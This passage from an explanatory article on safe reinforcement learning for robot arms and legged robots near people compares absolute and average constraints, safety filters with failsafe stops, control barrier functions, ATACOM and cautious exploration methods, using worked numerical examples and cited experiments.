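The strictest constraints must hold at every moment, like the earlier rule about the gripper's distance from the nearest person, so a careful approach in one episode can't compensate for a dangerous one in another. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives their general form as k(sₜ) ≤ 0, where k is a function of the robot's state.

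The condition has to be one the robot can control. Thumm and Althoff simulated a six-joint arm on a table where a person was working, much like the workbench example. They required the arm to stop before the person could reach it, as in speed and separation monitoring. They did not rule out all contact, because the person could walk into the arm while it stood still. A safety filter, which checks the policy's actions before the arm carries them out, enforced the stopping requirement from the first episode.

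An algorithm that aims for an absolute limit may not achieve it. *Saute RL* (2022) describes a method that gives the policy its remaining safety budget as an input and aims to keep every episode within that budget. In theory, the ideal policy for this problem does so with probability 1, but training may never reach that policy. In the comparison by Tomilin and colleagues, policies trained with this method met even the average limit in only 6 of 24 combinations of task and difficulty.

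Magliano and colleagues note that methods based on a cost budget are safe only once training has converged. Methods that enforce a condition at every step usually need an accurate model of the robot, and they can slow learning by ruling out too many actions. However, Thumm and Althoff found that their robot arm learned better with such a safeguard, because fewer episodes ended early in a collision.

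### Whether absolute safety is possible

Many people will object that absolute safety around humans is impossible, since sensors fail and people do unexpected things. Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024) support part of this objection in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*. In one experiment, a robot arm had to dodge balls thrown from random directions. A simulation could check whether the arm would avoid the current ball, but it couldn't predict where the next one would come from. They conclude that if obstacles move at random, engineers can only make probabilistic claims about collisions.

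But an engineer doesn't have to predict what the assembler will do if the safeguard allows for everything the assembler could do. Thumm and Althoff's safeguard considers every place a person could reach before the arm stops. Its guarantee depends on these assumptions:

- No part of the person moves faster than 2 metres per second.
- The sensors measure the person's position within a known error.
- The arm follows its planned motion exactly, including when it brakes.
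- The arm is standing still when the session begins.

If all the assumptions hold, a moving arm cannot hit the person, whatever the policy does. The chance that it hits the person is therefore no greater than the chance that at least one assumption fails. One could fail if the assembler stumbles or the sensor misses a gloved hand. The guarantee is "absolute" only given the assumptions, which are not certain to hold.

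The remaining risk is easier to manage than the risk from an unknown policy. Engineers can test the brakes and sensors without putting anyone in danger, and the results stay valid after a policy update if the tests covered the worst case. The tests must therefore include places the arm rarely visits at first. If the sensor works poorly behind the tray, the controller may stop the arm less often there, and the policy may learn to go there more often.

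A second safeguard can protect the assembler if an assumption behind the first one fails. Suppose, for illustration, that the sensor misses a hand in one episode in 1,000, and a separate limit that keeps contact harmless fails in one in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both happen in one episode in 10 million, so the chance of a harmful collision over 6,000 episodes is at most 0.06%, well below the 1% target. But a shared power fault or a wrong setting could disable both safeguards at once, so an engineer has to look for such common causes before multiplying the probabilities.

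The objection is much stronger for cars. A car that allowed for any pedestrian stepping into the road would have to drive very slowly past every pavement. To drive at normal speeds, it has to assume that people will behave reasonably, which is much less reliable than assuming a maximum hand speed.

### Where average limits are suitable

An average limit works well for effects that build up gradually and can be corrected later. Wear on the arm's gears is one example, because a gentler training session tomorrow can offset a hard one today. Energy use is another. Comfort may also qualify, since the assembler might tolerate a few abrupt movements or loud noises an hour, but not a constant series of them.

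An average limit on protective stops can also lead the learner to gradually find motions that trigger fewer of them. The separate safeguard still stops the arm whenever necessary, so if the policy exceeds the limit, the workshop loses time but the assembler is no less safe.

Some of these costs also need an absolute ceiling. A motor can run warm for a while if it cools down later, but it fails above a certain temperature. The engineer also shouldn't make the average limit stricter than necessary. Tomilin and colleagues found that tightening a cost limit from 25 to 15 reduced the reward much more than loosening the limit to 35 increased it.

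In simulation, average limits are acceptable even for collisions with people, because no real person is involved. Training should probably include these limits from the start. Tomilin and colleagues first trained a policy without constraints on the hardest version of the two-link arm task, then continued training with constrained methods. All but one of those methods still exceeded the limit after the second stage.

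## Checking every action before the robot moves

An absolute limit protects the assembler only if something enforces it at every step, however bad the policy still is. A safety filter, or shield, does this by checking each action before it reaches the motors and replacing or altering any that are unsafe. Training can start with random actions because the filter does not depend on anything the policy has learned.

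### A verified stop behind every movement

In Thumm and Althoff's simulated workspace, the policy picks a new goal position for the arm's joints every 200 milliseconds. This is frequent enough to plan a route around a person but not to protect them, because a hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 40 cm in that time. The filter therefore runs every 4 milliseconds, during which the hand moves at most 8 mm.

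Each check has four steps:

1. The filter plans the next 4 milliseconds of motion towards the policy's goal.
2. It adds a failsafe trajectory, which brakes the arm to a complete stop from the end of that short motion.
3. It calculates the space the arm will sweep through before it stands still, and all the space the person could reach in the same time at up to 2 metres per second. To keep this fast, it encloses arm and body parts in capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends.
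4. If the two spaces don't overlap, the arm carries out the 4 milliseconds of motion. If they do, it carries out the failsafe trajectory from the previous check.

The arm brakes along the path it was already following, so it can't swing sideways into something else as it stops. Each check took an average of 0.5 milliseconds on a laptop, well within the 4 milliseconds available.

The proof that this always works is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. Suppose that at some later step it has a verified stop available. If the next motion passes the check, the arm carries it out and has a new verified stop at the end. If it fails the check, the arm uses the stop it already has, which is still valid because the earlier check covered everything the person could do until the arm came to rest. In both cases the arm is safe at the next step, so it is safe after any number of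 steps, whatever the policy proposes.

### How fast the arm can brake

A failsafe trajectory is only useful if it is short. Thumm and Althoff let each joint turn at up to 2 radians per second (about 115 degrees per second). In normal motion, the joints accelerate and brake at up to 2 rad/s². For failsafe stops, the limit rises to 10 rad/s², the manufacturer's stated physical maximum.

Braking can't reach full strength instantly, because the joints also have a limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. If a joint turns at speed v, brakes with deceleration a and has a jerk limit j, it stops after

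T = v/a + a/j

and turns through an angle of vT/2 on the way. (This assumes that the joint was turning at constant speed and reaches its full deceleration.) The table applies the formula to a gripper 0.8 metres from a single moving joint, a distance invented for this example.

| | Normal limits | Failsafe limits |
|---|---|---|
| Deceleration and jerk | 2 rad/s², 15 rad/s³ | 10 rad/s², 400 rad/s³ |
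| Time to stop from 2 rad/s | 1.13 s | 0.225 s |
| Distance the gripper travels | 0.91 m | 0.18 m |
| Distance a hand travels at 2 m/s | 2.27 m | 0.45 m |
| Total | 3.18 m | 0.63 m |

With gentle braking, the arm could hardly ever move while someone was in the room. Failsafe braking lets it move at full speed towards a hand as close as about 63 cm, not counting any allowance for sensor errors. At a quarter of that speed, the arm stops in 0.075 seconds and the distance needed falls to about 17 cm.

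The protective distance calculated earlier for the workbench was based on the arm's top speed. The filter recalculates it for the arm's actual speed and direction, so an arm moving slowly, or away from the assembler, can often continue where a fixed distance would stop it.

### Results in simulated training

Thumm and Althoff trained the arm twice, once with the filter and once without, for 6,000 episodes each time. In the first experiment, the arm had to reach random goals while a simulated person walked up to the table and worked with a wrench. The arm had a dangerous collision in about 20% of episodes (roughly 1,200) without the filter and in none with it.

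The filtered and unfiltered arms both eventually reached the goal in about 65% of episodes, though the unfiltered arm learned slightly faster. About 10% of the filtered arm's episodes ended when the person walked into the stationary arm, and another 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way.

The second experiment placed the person on the shortest path to the goal, so the arm had to wait or go around. The unfiltered arm collided in almost every episode in the first half of training and in about a quarter of them in the second half, and it never learned to reach the goal. The filtered arm learned to move around the person, probably because it could continue after a stop and find another route. Neither a large penalty for collisions nor more frequent actions helped the unfiltered arm.

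Both experiments used the same recording of one person, shifted by up to 20 cm and one second between episodes. The arm may therefore have learned to avoid only those movements, and might do worse with someone else. The absence of dangerous collisions depends much less on the recording, since the filter accounts for any human movement up to 2 metres per second. But both experiments were simulations, in which the filter was given the person's position and the arm followed its commands closely.

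### Tests on physical robots

The filter later became a tool called SaRA shield. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated tasks in which robots work with people, uses two versions of it. The first stops the arm before any contact. According to the paper, this is too restrictive for handing over objects, so the second slows the arm to 5 mm per second before it can touch someone. At that speed, the arm needs 20 seconds to cover the last 10 cm.

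*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) replaces this fixed speed with a limit on the energy of a collision. At every check, its filter determines whether the arm could clamp a body part or only bump it. Clamping requires a surface behind the body part, a gap small enough to trap it and an arm moving towards that surface. If the filter rules out any of these, it applies the higher energy limit for free contact.

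The distinction matters most when the arm holds something with an edge. For an edge against the hand, the researchers use limits of 0.02 joules when the hand is clamped and 0.375 joules when it is free. The arm in their experiments had an effective mass of 4.26 kg, so from E = ½mv², it could move at up to about 0.10 m/s with the hand clamped and 0.42 m/s with it free.

To compare safeguards, the researchers recorded six people in the arm's workspace doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, while the arm stood still. They then simulated how much of its planned motion the arm would have completed under each safeguard.

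| Safeguard (blunt gripper) | Motion completed |
|---|---|
| Stop whenever someone is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 7% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 39% |
| Stop at the last safe moment, as in the 2022 filter | 59% |
| Limit contact energy, treating every contact as clamping | 82% |
| Limit contact energy according to the type of contact | 93% |

A training session that needs ten hours of motion would take about 11 hours with the last method, 17 hours with the 2022 filter and 147 hours with the fixed stopping zone. So a better filter also makes training practical and removes a temptation to switch the safeguard off. Thumm and colleagues also warn that even a light robot can injure someone at 0.25 m/s if the contact is sharp. This is consistent with the earlier estimate for the workbench, which was 0.14 m/s for a sharp part against a clamped hand.

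Beside a real person, a physical arm completed 94% of its motion with the new filter and 56% with the older one. The researchers then drove the arm into a force-measuring device, taking five measurements for each of 20 combinations of body part and contact shape. No measured peak exceeded its limit. In a second test, the arm struck a pendulum and never transferred more energy to it than the filter allowed.

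These collision tests check the force limits but not the detection of people, because the researchers entered the position of the body part by hand. The arm also followed a fixed pick-and-place motion. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) applied a related filter to policies trained by imitation. Their robot sorted blocks next to a person, took blocks from a moving hand and fed someone with a fork. This is good evidence that the method can run on a real arm with a learned policy, but it does not cover the hardest case for the workbench, an arm exploring by trial and error beside a person.

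### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function instead slows or redirects the arm as it gets closer to danger, changing the policy's action as little as possible.

The engineer chooses a function h of the robot's state that is positive where the robot is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, give the usual rule for permitted actions:

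dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. h can fall quickly when the robot is far from the edge of the safe region, but it cannot fall at the edge, so a robot that starts in the safe region stays there.

Suppose the gripper moves in a straight line towards a hand that is lying still, and must stay at least 0.2 metres away. If x is the distance to the hand, then h = x − 0.2. If v is the speed of approach, then dh/dt = −v. With α(h) = 2h, the rule becomes −v + 2(x − 0.2) ≥ 0, which gives the permitted speed:

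v ≤ 2(x − 0.2)

| Distance to the hand | Highest permitted approach speed |
|---|---|
| 0.70 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.45 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.25 m | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.20 m | 0 |

If the policy commands a forward speed of 0.8 m/s at a distance of 0.45 metres, the filter sends 0.5 m/s to the motors. It leaves commands to back away unchanged. If the policy keeps commanding 0.8 m/s forward, the distance beyond the 0.2-metre limit shrinks in proportion to e^(−2t), so the gripper approaches the limit but never crosses it. The same principle applies to a robot with six joints, but the filter must solve a small optimisation problem for every command to find the closest permitted action.

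The factor of 2 was a choice, and a larger factor k lets the arm approach faster but requires harder braking. An arm moving at the limit has v = kh, so it decelerates at kv. The workbench arm can brake at 5 m/s², so at 1 m/s the factor can't be more than 5. With a factor of 10, the calculation would still permit fast approaches, but the arm couldn't slow down in time and would cross the limit.

The rule is harder to satisfy when the hand also approaches the arm at speed w, because then dh/dt = −v − w and the permitted speed drops to 2(x − 0.2) − w. For a hand 0.7 metres away that could approach at 2 m/s, the permitted speed is −1 m/s, so the arm would have to retreat at 1 m/s. That may be impossible, for example if there is a wall behind the arm.

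Two rules can also contradict each other. If two hands approach the gripper from opposite sides, each at 0.5 m/s and 0.3 metres away, one rule requires the gripper to move left at 0.3 m/s or faster and the other requires it to move right at 0.3 m/s or faster. Kiemel and colleagues point out that an earlier filter, which also solved an optimisation problem at each step, may have no permitted action left when its constraints conflict. A filter with a failsafe trajectory avoids this problem because it always has a stop ready, but the hands may still touch the stationary arm.

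### Rebuilding the action space

ATACOM, the method behind the air hockey results mentioned earlier, converts any command the policy sends into a motion that satisfies the constraints.

A single joint shows how this works. Its angle q must not exceed q_max. ATACOM introduces a slack variable μ = q_max − q, which is the room left before the limit. Since q + μ has to stay constant, the joint can only move forward by using up room. Magliano and colleagues let the room change at a rate of (e^(βμ) − 1) times a control input, and this factor falls to zero when no room is left. In a simplified version of their calculation, a command u then turns the joint at

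dq/dt = u · A/√(1 + A²), where A = e^(βμ) − 1

With β = 4 (an invented value), a command of 1 rad/s has these effects:

| Room left | Actual joint speed |
|---|---|
| 1 rad | 1.00 rad/s |
| 0.1 rad | 0.44 rad/s |
| 0.02 rad | 0.08 rad/s |
| 0 | 0 |

With more joints and constraints, the permitted combinations of position and slack form a curved surface, and ATACOM allows only motion tangent to it. The Robohub article compares this to a point on a sphere, which stays on the sphere as long as its velocity is tangent to the surface. But a real controller sends commands at intervals, and a short straight step along a tangent ends slightly off the sphere. These errors add up, so ATACOM includes a correction that pulls the robot back toward the surface. Sending commands more often makes the remaining violations smaller but can't eliminate them.

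As a side effect, the original method slowed motion away from a limit as much as motion towards it. In the example, a joint with 0.02 radians of room left would also retreat at only 0.08 rad/s, so an exploring robot that came close to a limit tended to stay there.

Directional constraints, the 2026 change by Magliano and colleagues, fix this. Before converting a command, the method calculates whether the command would move the robot towards or away from each limit, and ignores the limits the robot would move away from. The researchers tested the method in simulation on two air hockey arms and a drone that had to follow a target around an obstacle. The robots learned faster on all three tasks, and violations stayed close to zero.

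But in the first stage of training, the new version could cause more violations than the original because the robot moved more freely. Faster play also produced small violations because the model left out the motors' torques and the low-level controller. This is a reasonable trade at the edge of an air hockey table but a bad one around people, because the early policy most needs a strict filter.

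ATACOM is better suited to limits that depend on the robot alone, such as joint angles or the surface of the bench. In the Robohub article, its developers give the example of a prey animal that avoids each predator at every step but can still be trapped by the group. Two hands closing in on a gripper could trap it in the same way. *X-Safe* (2026), a filter that blocks unsafe actions for different kinds of robot arm, has a similar restriction. Its guarantee held in hardware tests, but it applies only to surroundings that hardly move, and an assembler's hands move too much.

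At the workbench, ATACOM could keep the arm off the bench and within its joint limits, and a filter with failsafe trajectories could protect the assembler. The failsafe filter should run last so that nothing can change a command after it has been checked.

### Slower or faster learning

A filter can slow learning, especially at the start of training, as Magliano and colleagues found with the original ATACOM. In the 2022 experiments, the unfiltered arm did slightly better than the filtered one on random goals, which is consistent with this.

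In other cases, filters speed up learning, as in the test where the arm had to move around a person. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another example, a simple grid world where a simulated agent could slip into lava. Before training, a program calculated the risk of every action in every position, and the filter then removed the actions above a set risk. The filtered learner reached a high reward early with few violations. The unfiltered one also reached a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training. Magliano and colleagues found that a standard algorithm couldn't learn their hardest air hockey task without the information in the constraints.

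The difference probably depends on whether a mistake ends the episode, as a collision or a fall into lava does. If it does, a filter gives the learner more useful experience. The filter mostly hinders learning if the robot can carry on after a violation. Training at the workbench should resemble the first case, because a collision with the assembler would end the episode and probably the session.

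### A policy that leans on its filter

Suppose the arm heads straight for the tray even when the assembler's forearm is in the way. The filter stops the arm, the forearm moves, and the arm continues and completes the delivery. If the reward depends only on success, this delivery gets the same reward as one without a stop, so the reward does not train the policy to avoid the forearm.

The training data reinforce the habit. In the procedure Thumm and Althoff used, the learner stores the action the policy proposed together with what happened next, so the data show that an action aimed at a nearby person leads to a stop. This is true only while the filter is running. If somebody later switches the filter off, or copies the policy to an arm without one, the same action leads to a collision.

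The workshop should therefore keep the filter on the arm permanently, even after training. It can discourage the habit by penalizing each stop slightly, for example through the average limit on protective stops described earlier. It should also record how often the filter intervenes for each version of the policy. A steady decrease is usually a good sign, but a sudden drop needs checking because a sensor may have stopped detecting hands.

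### States that were missing from the training data

Adding a filter to a policy that was trained without one can cause another problem. When the filter steers the arm around an obstacle, the arm can reach positions that never appeared in the demonstrations, where the policy's next actions may make little sense.

Römer and colleagues tested safety filters on three simulated tasks, such as lifting a block, while a ball moved across the table. Without a filter, the policy succeeded in 91% of attempts on average. With a control barrier function, which pushed the arm off its path, it succeeded in only 4%. Their own filter slows or stops the arm along the path the policy planned. With this filter, the policy succeeded in 69% of attempts when the filter had to prevent all contact and 72% when it allowed gentle contact.

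That loss still looks considerable, but most of it seems to come from the new path planning rather than the filter. A version listed as "off", presumably with the new planning and no safety checks, scored 70%. The researchers also left direct speed measurements out of the policy's input. A policy that receives only camera images and joint angles can't easily distinguish a moving arm from a paused one, so a stop doesn't put it in an unfamiliar situation.

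If an obstacle never moves, an arm that brakes along its planned path will wait forever. Huang and colleagues instead used a control barrier function to steer the arm around obstacles, and changed the demonstrations so that the policy could handle the detours.

They tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on a physical arm. These large pretrained networks turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an object blocking the direct path. Every model trained on the same number of demonstrations. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded without a collision, with 20 attempts per result.

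| Demonstrations and filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths, no filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct paths, filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths, filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Paths around obstacles, filter | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The arm hit the object every time without the filter and never with it. However, the filtered arm usually failed at the task until the training data included other routes. People could record these routes without putting obstacles in the way, because curved paths and paths shifted to one side gave the policy enough experience of the places where the filter later sent it.

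Training on better demonstrations didn't remove the need for the filter. Without it, π0.5 policies trained on the two improved sets avoided collisions in only 80% and 65% of attempts at the sponge task. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures fell to 50% and 35%.

The study used policies that were already trained and objects that didn't move. Its filter modelled only the gripper, so it would not have stopped the robot's elbow from hitting someone. The filter also relied on a neural network to find the obstacle in the camera image, which makes it a poor basis for protecting people.

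The 4% success rate in the earlier comparison isn't typical of control barrier functions, which worked well here once the training data suited them. Which kind of filter is better depends on the obstacle. A hand over the tray usually moves away within seconds, so the workbench arm should brake along its path and wait. If someone leaves a toolbox in the way, the arm needs either a policy that can take other routes or a person to move the toolbox.

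### When the filter's assumptions fail

The filter's guarantee depends on the assumptions listed earlier. In the braking example, the arm could move at full speed towards a hand 63 cm away. The table shows how much further the arm and hand could travel towards each other if one assumption were wrong. The extra distance depends on which assumption fails.

| What goes wrong | Additional distance |
|---|---|
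| The filter assumes 1.6 m/s, but the hand moves at 2 m/s | 9 cm |
| The filter assumes 2 m/s, but the hand moves at 3 m/s | 23 cm |
| Position data arrive 0.1 seconds later than assumed | 36 cm |
| The brakes deliver only half the assumed deceleration | 53 cm |

The two filters in the first row use different limits for human speed. The limit was 2 m/s in the 2022 filter, but Thumm and colleagues later assumed only 1.6 m/s, the standard value for walking. The higher value is safer for an assembler who reaches across the bench, though someone who snatches a hand away from a hot part may move even faster than 2 m/s.

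Delay and weak brakes are more dangerous in this example, but also easier to test. The engineer can measure how long the arm takes to stop after a hand moves, and repeat the measurement with the heaviest part in the gripper. The filter's computer can also freeze, so the motor controller should store the last verified failsafe trajectory and carry it out by itself if no new command arrives in time.

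An undetected person is the worst case, because the filter then calculates no reachable space for that person. Thumm and colleagues tracked people with a motion-tracking system. Many such systems follow markers worn on the body, and a coworker leaning over the assembler's shoulder would not be wearing any. Laser scanners, depth cameras and light curtains can also supply positions to the filter, but these are usually less precise, so the robot stops more often. In areas the sensors don't cover, such as behind the robot's arm, the filter should allow for a hand appearing at any moment.

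The person's own movement can also cause an injury that the energy limit doesn't cover. Thumm and colleagues assume people don't actively move into harmful contact. But the assembler could reach quickly for a screw and hit the edge of a steel part while the arm is within its limit or even standing still.

Kiemel and colleagues list other ways a check of future motion can fail. The situation may already be dangerous when the filter starts, for example because somebody is leaning on the arm. The check may also cover too short a period and miss a collision that happens just after it. A failsafe trajectory that ends in a complete stop avoids this second error, but only if the robot is safe once it has stopped.

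Stopping often isn't safe. In one experiment with thrown balls, a ball could hit the robot even when the robot was still, so the researchers trained a backup policy to dodge. This learned recovery policy has no comparable proof of safety. An arm that has clamped a hand must open or move back, since stopping would keep the hand trapped. In the feeding task that Römer and colleagues tested, a fork that stops inside someone's mouth can still hurt them if they turn their head.

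For other robots, such as humanoids, the engineer has to replace "stopped" with a state that the robot can hold safely. A drone can't cut its motors in the air. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause an accident, so its failsafe trajectory has to end on the hard shoulder. Before every manoeuvre, the filter must check that the route there is clear.

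## Exploring cautiously when the robot's behaviour is uncertain

A safety filter has to predict how the robot will move and how quickly it can stop. For some robots, nobody can predict this reliably. A four-legged robot may step onto a wet floor, a drone may pick up a parcel of unknown weight, and the workbench arm may get a heavier gripper that makes it swing past its target. The engineer can measure these effects only by running the robot, and a bad run may cause the accident the filter was meant to prevent.

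Methods for this situation start from behaviour the engineer knows to be safe. The robot tries something slightly different, and a statistical model estimates the results of going further and how uncertain each estimate is. The robot may go further only where even a pessimistic estimate stays within the safety limit.

### Tuning one controller setting

Safe Bayesian optimisation applies this idea to a few adjustable numbers. Suppose the engineer wants to raise the arm's controller gain, which determines how hard the motors pull the arm towards its target. A higher gain gets the arm to the tray faster but makes it overshoot. The arm is in the empty cell, and an overshoot of more than 10 mm would break a camera behind the tray. At a gain of 2, the arm overshoots by a harmless 2 mm.

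The engineer uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar settings give similar results. For every untested gain x, it gives a best estimate μ(x) of the overshoot and a standard deviation σ(x). The confidence interval runs from μ(x) − βσ(x) to μ(x) + βσ(x), where β sets how cautious the engineer is. The next trial uses the highest gain for which

μ(x) + βσ(x) ≤ 10 mm

In this invented example, β is 2 and the engineer tries only whole-number gains. Before any measurements, the model predicts an overshoot of 8 mm with a standard deviation of 4 mm at every gain. The correlation between the overshoots at two gains that differ by D is e^(−D²/8), and measurement errors are negligible.

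| Measurements so far | Gain considered | Best estimate | Upper end of interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm at gain 2 | 3 | 2.7 mm | 6.5 mm | Try it |
| 2 mm at gain 2 | 4 | 4.4 mm | 10.7 mm | Wait |
| Also 3 mm at gain 3 | 4 | 4.8 mm | 7.2 mm | Try it |
| Also 3 mm at gain 3 | 5 | 6.5 mm | 11.7 mm | Wait |
| Also 6 mm at gain 4 | 5 | 9.0 mm | 10.7 mm | Stop |

The first measurement was not enough to permit gain 4, but the trial at gain 3 narrowed the interval enough to permit it. Gain 5 is probably safe too, since the best estimate is below 10 mm, but that estimate is still too uncertain to satisfy the rule. The engineer can settle for gain 4 or try 4.5.

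With β = 2, the interval covers about 95% of the probability at any single gain. A guarantee for all gains and all trials together needs a larger β. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use

β = B + √(2(γ + 1 + ln(m/δ)))

B limits how far the true curve can depart from the model's initial expectation, γ measures how much the trials could have revealed, m is the number of predicted quantities and δ is the accepted chance that the intervals are wrong. The first measurement was 1.5 standard deviations from the expected 8 mm, so B must be at least 1.5. With m = 1 and δ = 0.01, β is then at least 4.8. This raises the upper end of the interval for gain 3 to nearly 12 mm, so the engineer would have to use smaller steps from the start.

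Wendl and colleagues note that safe Bayesian optimisation has worked on real systems but can handle only a few parameters. It also typically treats each trial as a single measurement, without modelling how one action leads to the next. It can tune a controller but can't train a neural network with thousands of parameters to fetch parts.

### Testing a policy on several possible robots

To train a whole policy, the engineer needs a model that predicts the robot's next state from its current state and action. The data will fit many such models, especially early on. The method by Vignola and colleagues therefore tests each new policy on a set of different models before the real robot runs it:

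1. Before training, the algorithm draws a random set of models that agree with what the engineer already knows about the robot.
2. After each episode, it adjusts any model whose predictions fall outside the confidence intervals that the new data allow.
3. It looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward whose expected cost stays below the limit, minus a margin, in every one of the models.
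4. The policy must also visit enough situations where the predictions are still uncertain, so that the episode is informative. Training ends when no safe policy can do this.

Suppose the workbench arm carries parts of unknown weight, and the engineer limits knocks against the tray to an average of 0.1 per episode. With a margin of 0.02, a policy may cause at most 0.08 knocks per episode in each model. These are invented predictions for two policies:

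| Policy | If parts are light | If parts are medium | If parts are heavy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Slow | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The new method rejects the fast policy because it would break the limit if the parts were heavy, although an engineer who looked only at the average would allow it. If the slow episodes show that the parts are not heavy, the algorithm corrects the third model and may then permit the fast policy.

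Vignola and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, every policy run during training stays within the limit with high probability. The limit applies to expected cost, so it has the weaknesses of average constraints described earlier. The margin also grows with the square of the episode's length, which makes the proof hard to use for long tasks.

In simulations of swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, the method used 30 sampled models and stayed within the limit throughout training. A version that used only the average model exceeded the limit in both tasks.

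The researchers also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind some tyres. The car received 60 commands a second, and delays in the motors and tracking cameras made it harder to control. They first collected 25,000 steps of driving with a safe but slow policy, then trained for 75 episodes and repeated the experiment three times. They limited the kinetic energy the car could lose in collisions, but allowed light contact with the tyres. The car earned more reward than with its starting policy and stayed within the limit. A comparison version that averaged the models' predictions of this energy loss lost more energy in collisions during training.

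The proof doesn't cover the race car, because its models were neural networks instead of Gaussian processes. The experiment also used only five models, far too few for the theorem, which needs at least one to be close to the real car. The car's state consists of seven quantities. If a sampled model had an independent 50% chance of being close for each quantity, only one model in 128 would be close for all seven, and it would take about 590 models to have a 99% chance of including at least one. The theorem describes the worst case, and five networks were enough in these runs, but the evidence for the car's safety comes from the experiment alone.

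### Falling back on a cautious policy

Wendl and colleagues start with a complete policy that is safe but performs poorly. It may come from a simulator or recorded data. During each episode, the robot follows a newer, learned policy for as long as switching back to the cautious one would still keep the robot safe.

Before every action, the algorithm adds the cost the robot has already incurred to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come. That estimate assumes that the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy to the end. If the total is below the limit, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise it follows the cautious policy. With a limit of 15 and no discounting, an episode might include these moments:

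| Cost so far | Estimated cost to come | Total | Policy in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | Learned |
| 5 | 7 | 12 | Learned |
| 9 | 8 | 17 | Cautious |

The robot can switch to the cautious policy in time because the previous check already accounted for the cost of finishing the episode with it. This fallback resembles a failsafe trajectory, except that it is a slower route and its guarantee concerns expected cost.

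Between episodes, the learned policy practises in a model of the robot, where it can take risks without harm. The simulated episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over, and the learned policy gets only the reward that the cautious policy is expected to earn from there. It can earn more by finding a fast route that never triggers the takeover. Without this rule, costs remained high in two simulated tasks. The algorithm also adds a bonus for visiting uncertain situations, because the data from them let the robot be less cautious later.

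In one simulated navigation task, a simpler fallback that just braked also kept the robot within the limit. However, the robot learned more slowly than with the cautious policy, because it could not use that policy as a guide to the goal. The choice of fallback can therefore affect training time as well as safety.

The method was also tested on a real race car, with a cautious policy from a physics simulator and three tyres in front of the goal. Across five repetitions, the car ended training with about twice the reward of the cautious policy and stayed within its cost limit. A second experiment replaced the simulator with roughly ten minutes of recorded driving, and the car again improved without exceeding the limit.

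Neither race-car study mentions anyone near the car, and their cost functions do not count contact with people. Both studies defined "safe" as not hitting tyres too hard on average. That standard may be acceptable for a toy-sized car hitting a tyre, but it does not justify letting a person stand on the track.

### Recovery policies and Google's walking robot

A walking robot can't just brake when it starts to fall, so Google's four-legged robot had a separate recovery policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains when that policy took control and when it gave control back.

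On the 12.7 kg robot, the recovery controller took over if any of these things happened:

- The robot's body was lower than 20 cm or higher than 30 cm.
- It tilted more than 0.26 radians (about 15 degrees) sideways, forwards or backwards.
- It moved sideways faster than 0.5 metres per second.
- It rolled to one side faster than 0.5 radians per second.

The researchers counted a fall only when the body dropped below 10 cm, so the controller had some room to prevent one. They chose the first thresholds from a theory of where a robot must place its feet to keep its balance, then adjusted them on the real robot while it followed a random policy. The published counts cover only the training that followed, so they exclude any falls during this adjustment.

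Returning control too early could make it switch back and forth between the two controllers. In simulation, the system therefore returned control to the learning policy only if it predicted that the robot would stay clear of the thresholds for a set time under that policy. The table gives results for learning a narrow "catwalk" gait, with about 13,600 attempts in each case.

| Time predicted ahead | Falls | Steps under the recovery policy | Final reward |
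|---|---|---|---|
| None | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| 0.16 seconds | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| 0.32 seconds | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |

Looking further ahead prevented many falls but gave the learner less time in control. Stricter thresholds had a similar effect. The strictest thresholds reduced falls from 335 to 275, but the reward dropped by more than half.

Yang's summary for Google describes this prediction as part of the system, but the team did not use it on the physical robot because it took too much computing time. Instead, the recovery controller kept control for one second. The team used a conventional recovery controller tuned in simulation because it worked better on the real robot than a learned recovery policy.

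The robot fell four times in 28 minutes of learning to balance on two legs, but not at all in 74 minutes of learning the other two skills. In the balancing task, the recovery controller was active for 82.5% of the steps at first and still active for 67.5% at the end. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the recovery controller can fail, though they call this uncommon.

### What has followed since 2022

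Some later work examines how the learner uses data collected while it was not in control. The 2022 system recorded the action the learning policy had proposed, subtracted a penalty and combined this with what the robot did under the recovery controller. Daneshmand and colleagues argue that such records distort updates in algorithms that assume the learner chose every action.

Their own method leaves the recovery steps out of the main update. It separately teaches the policy to imitate the recovery controller, but only when the recovery succeeds. It also starts with a small safe region and gradually enlarges it during training, which gives the learner more freedom.

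This made the largest difference on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose recovery policy was unreliable. In a test, Ant completed only 70% to 91% of recoveries, compared with 97% to 100% for the other two robots. The table compares the average number of falls during training on Ant and on a simulated Unitree Go1, another four-legged robot.

| Method | Falls on Ant | Falls on Go1 |
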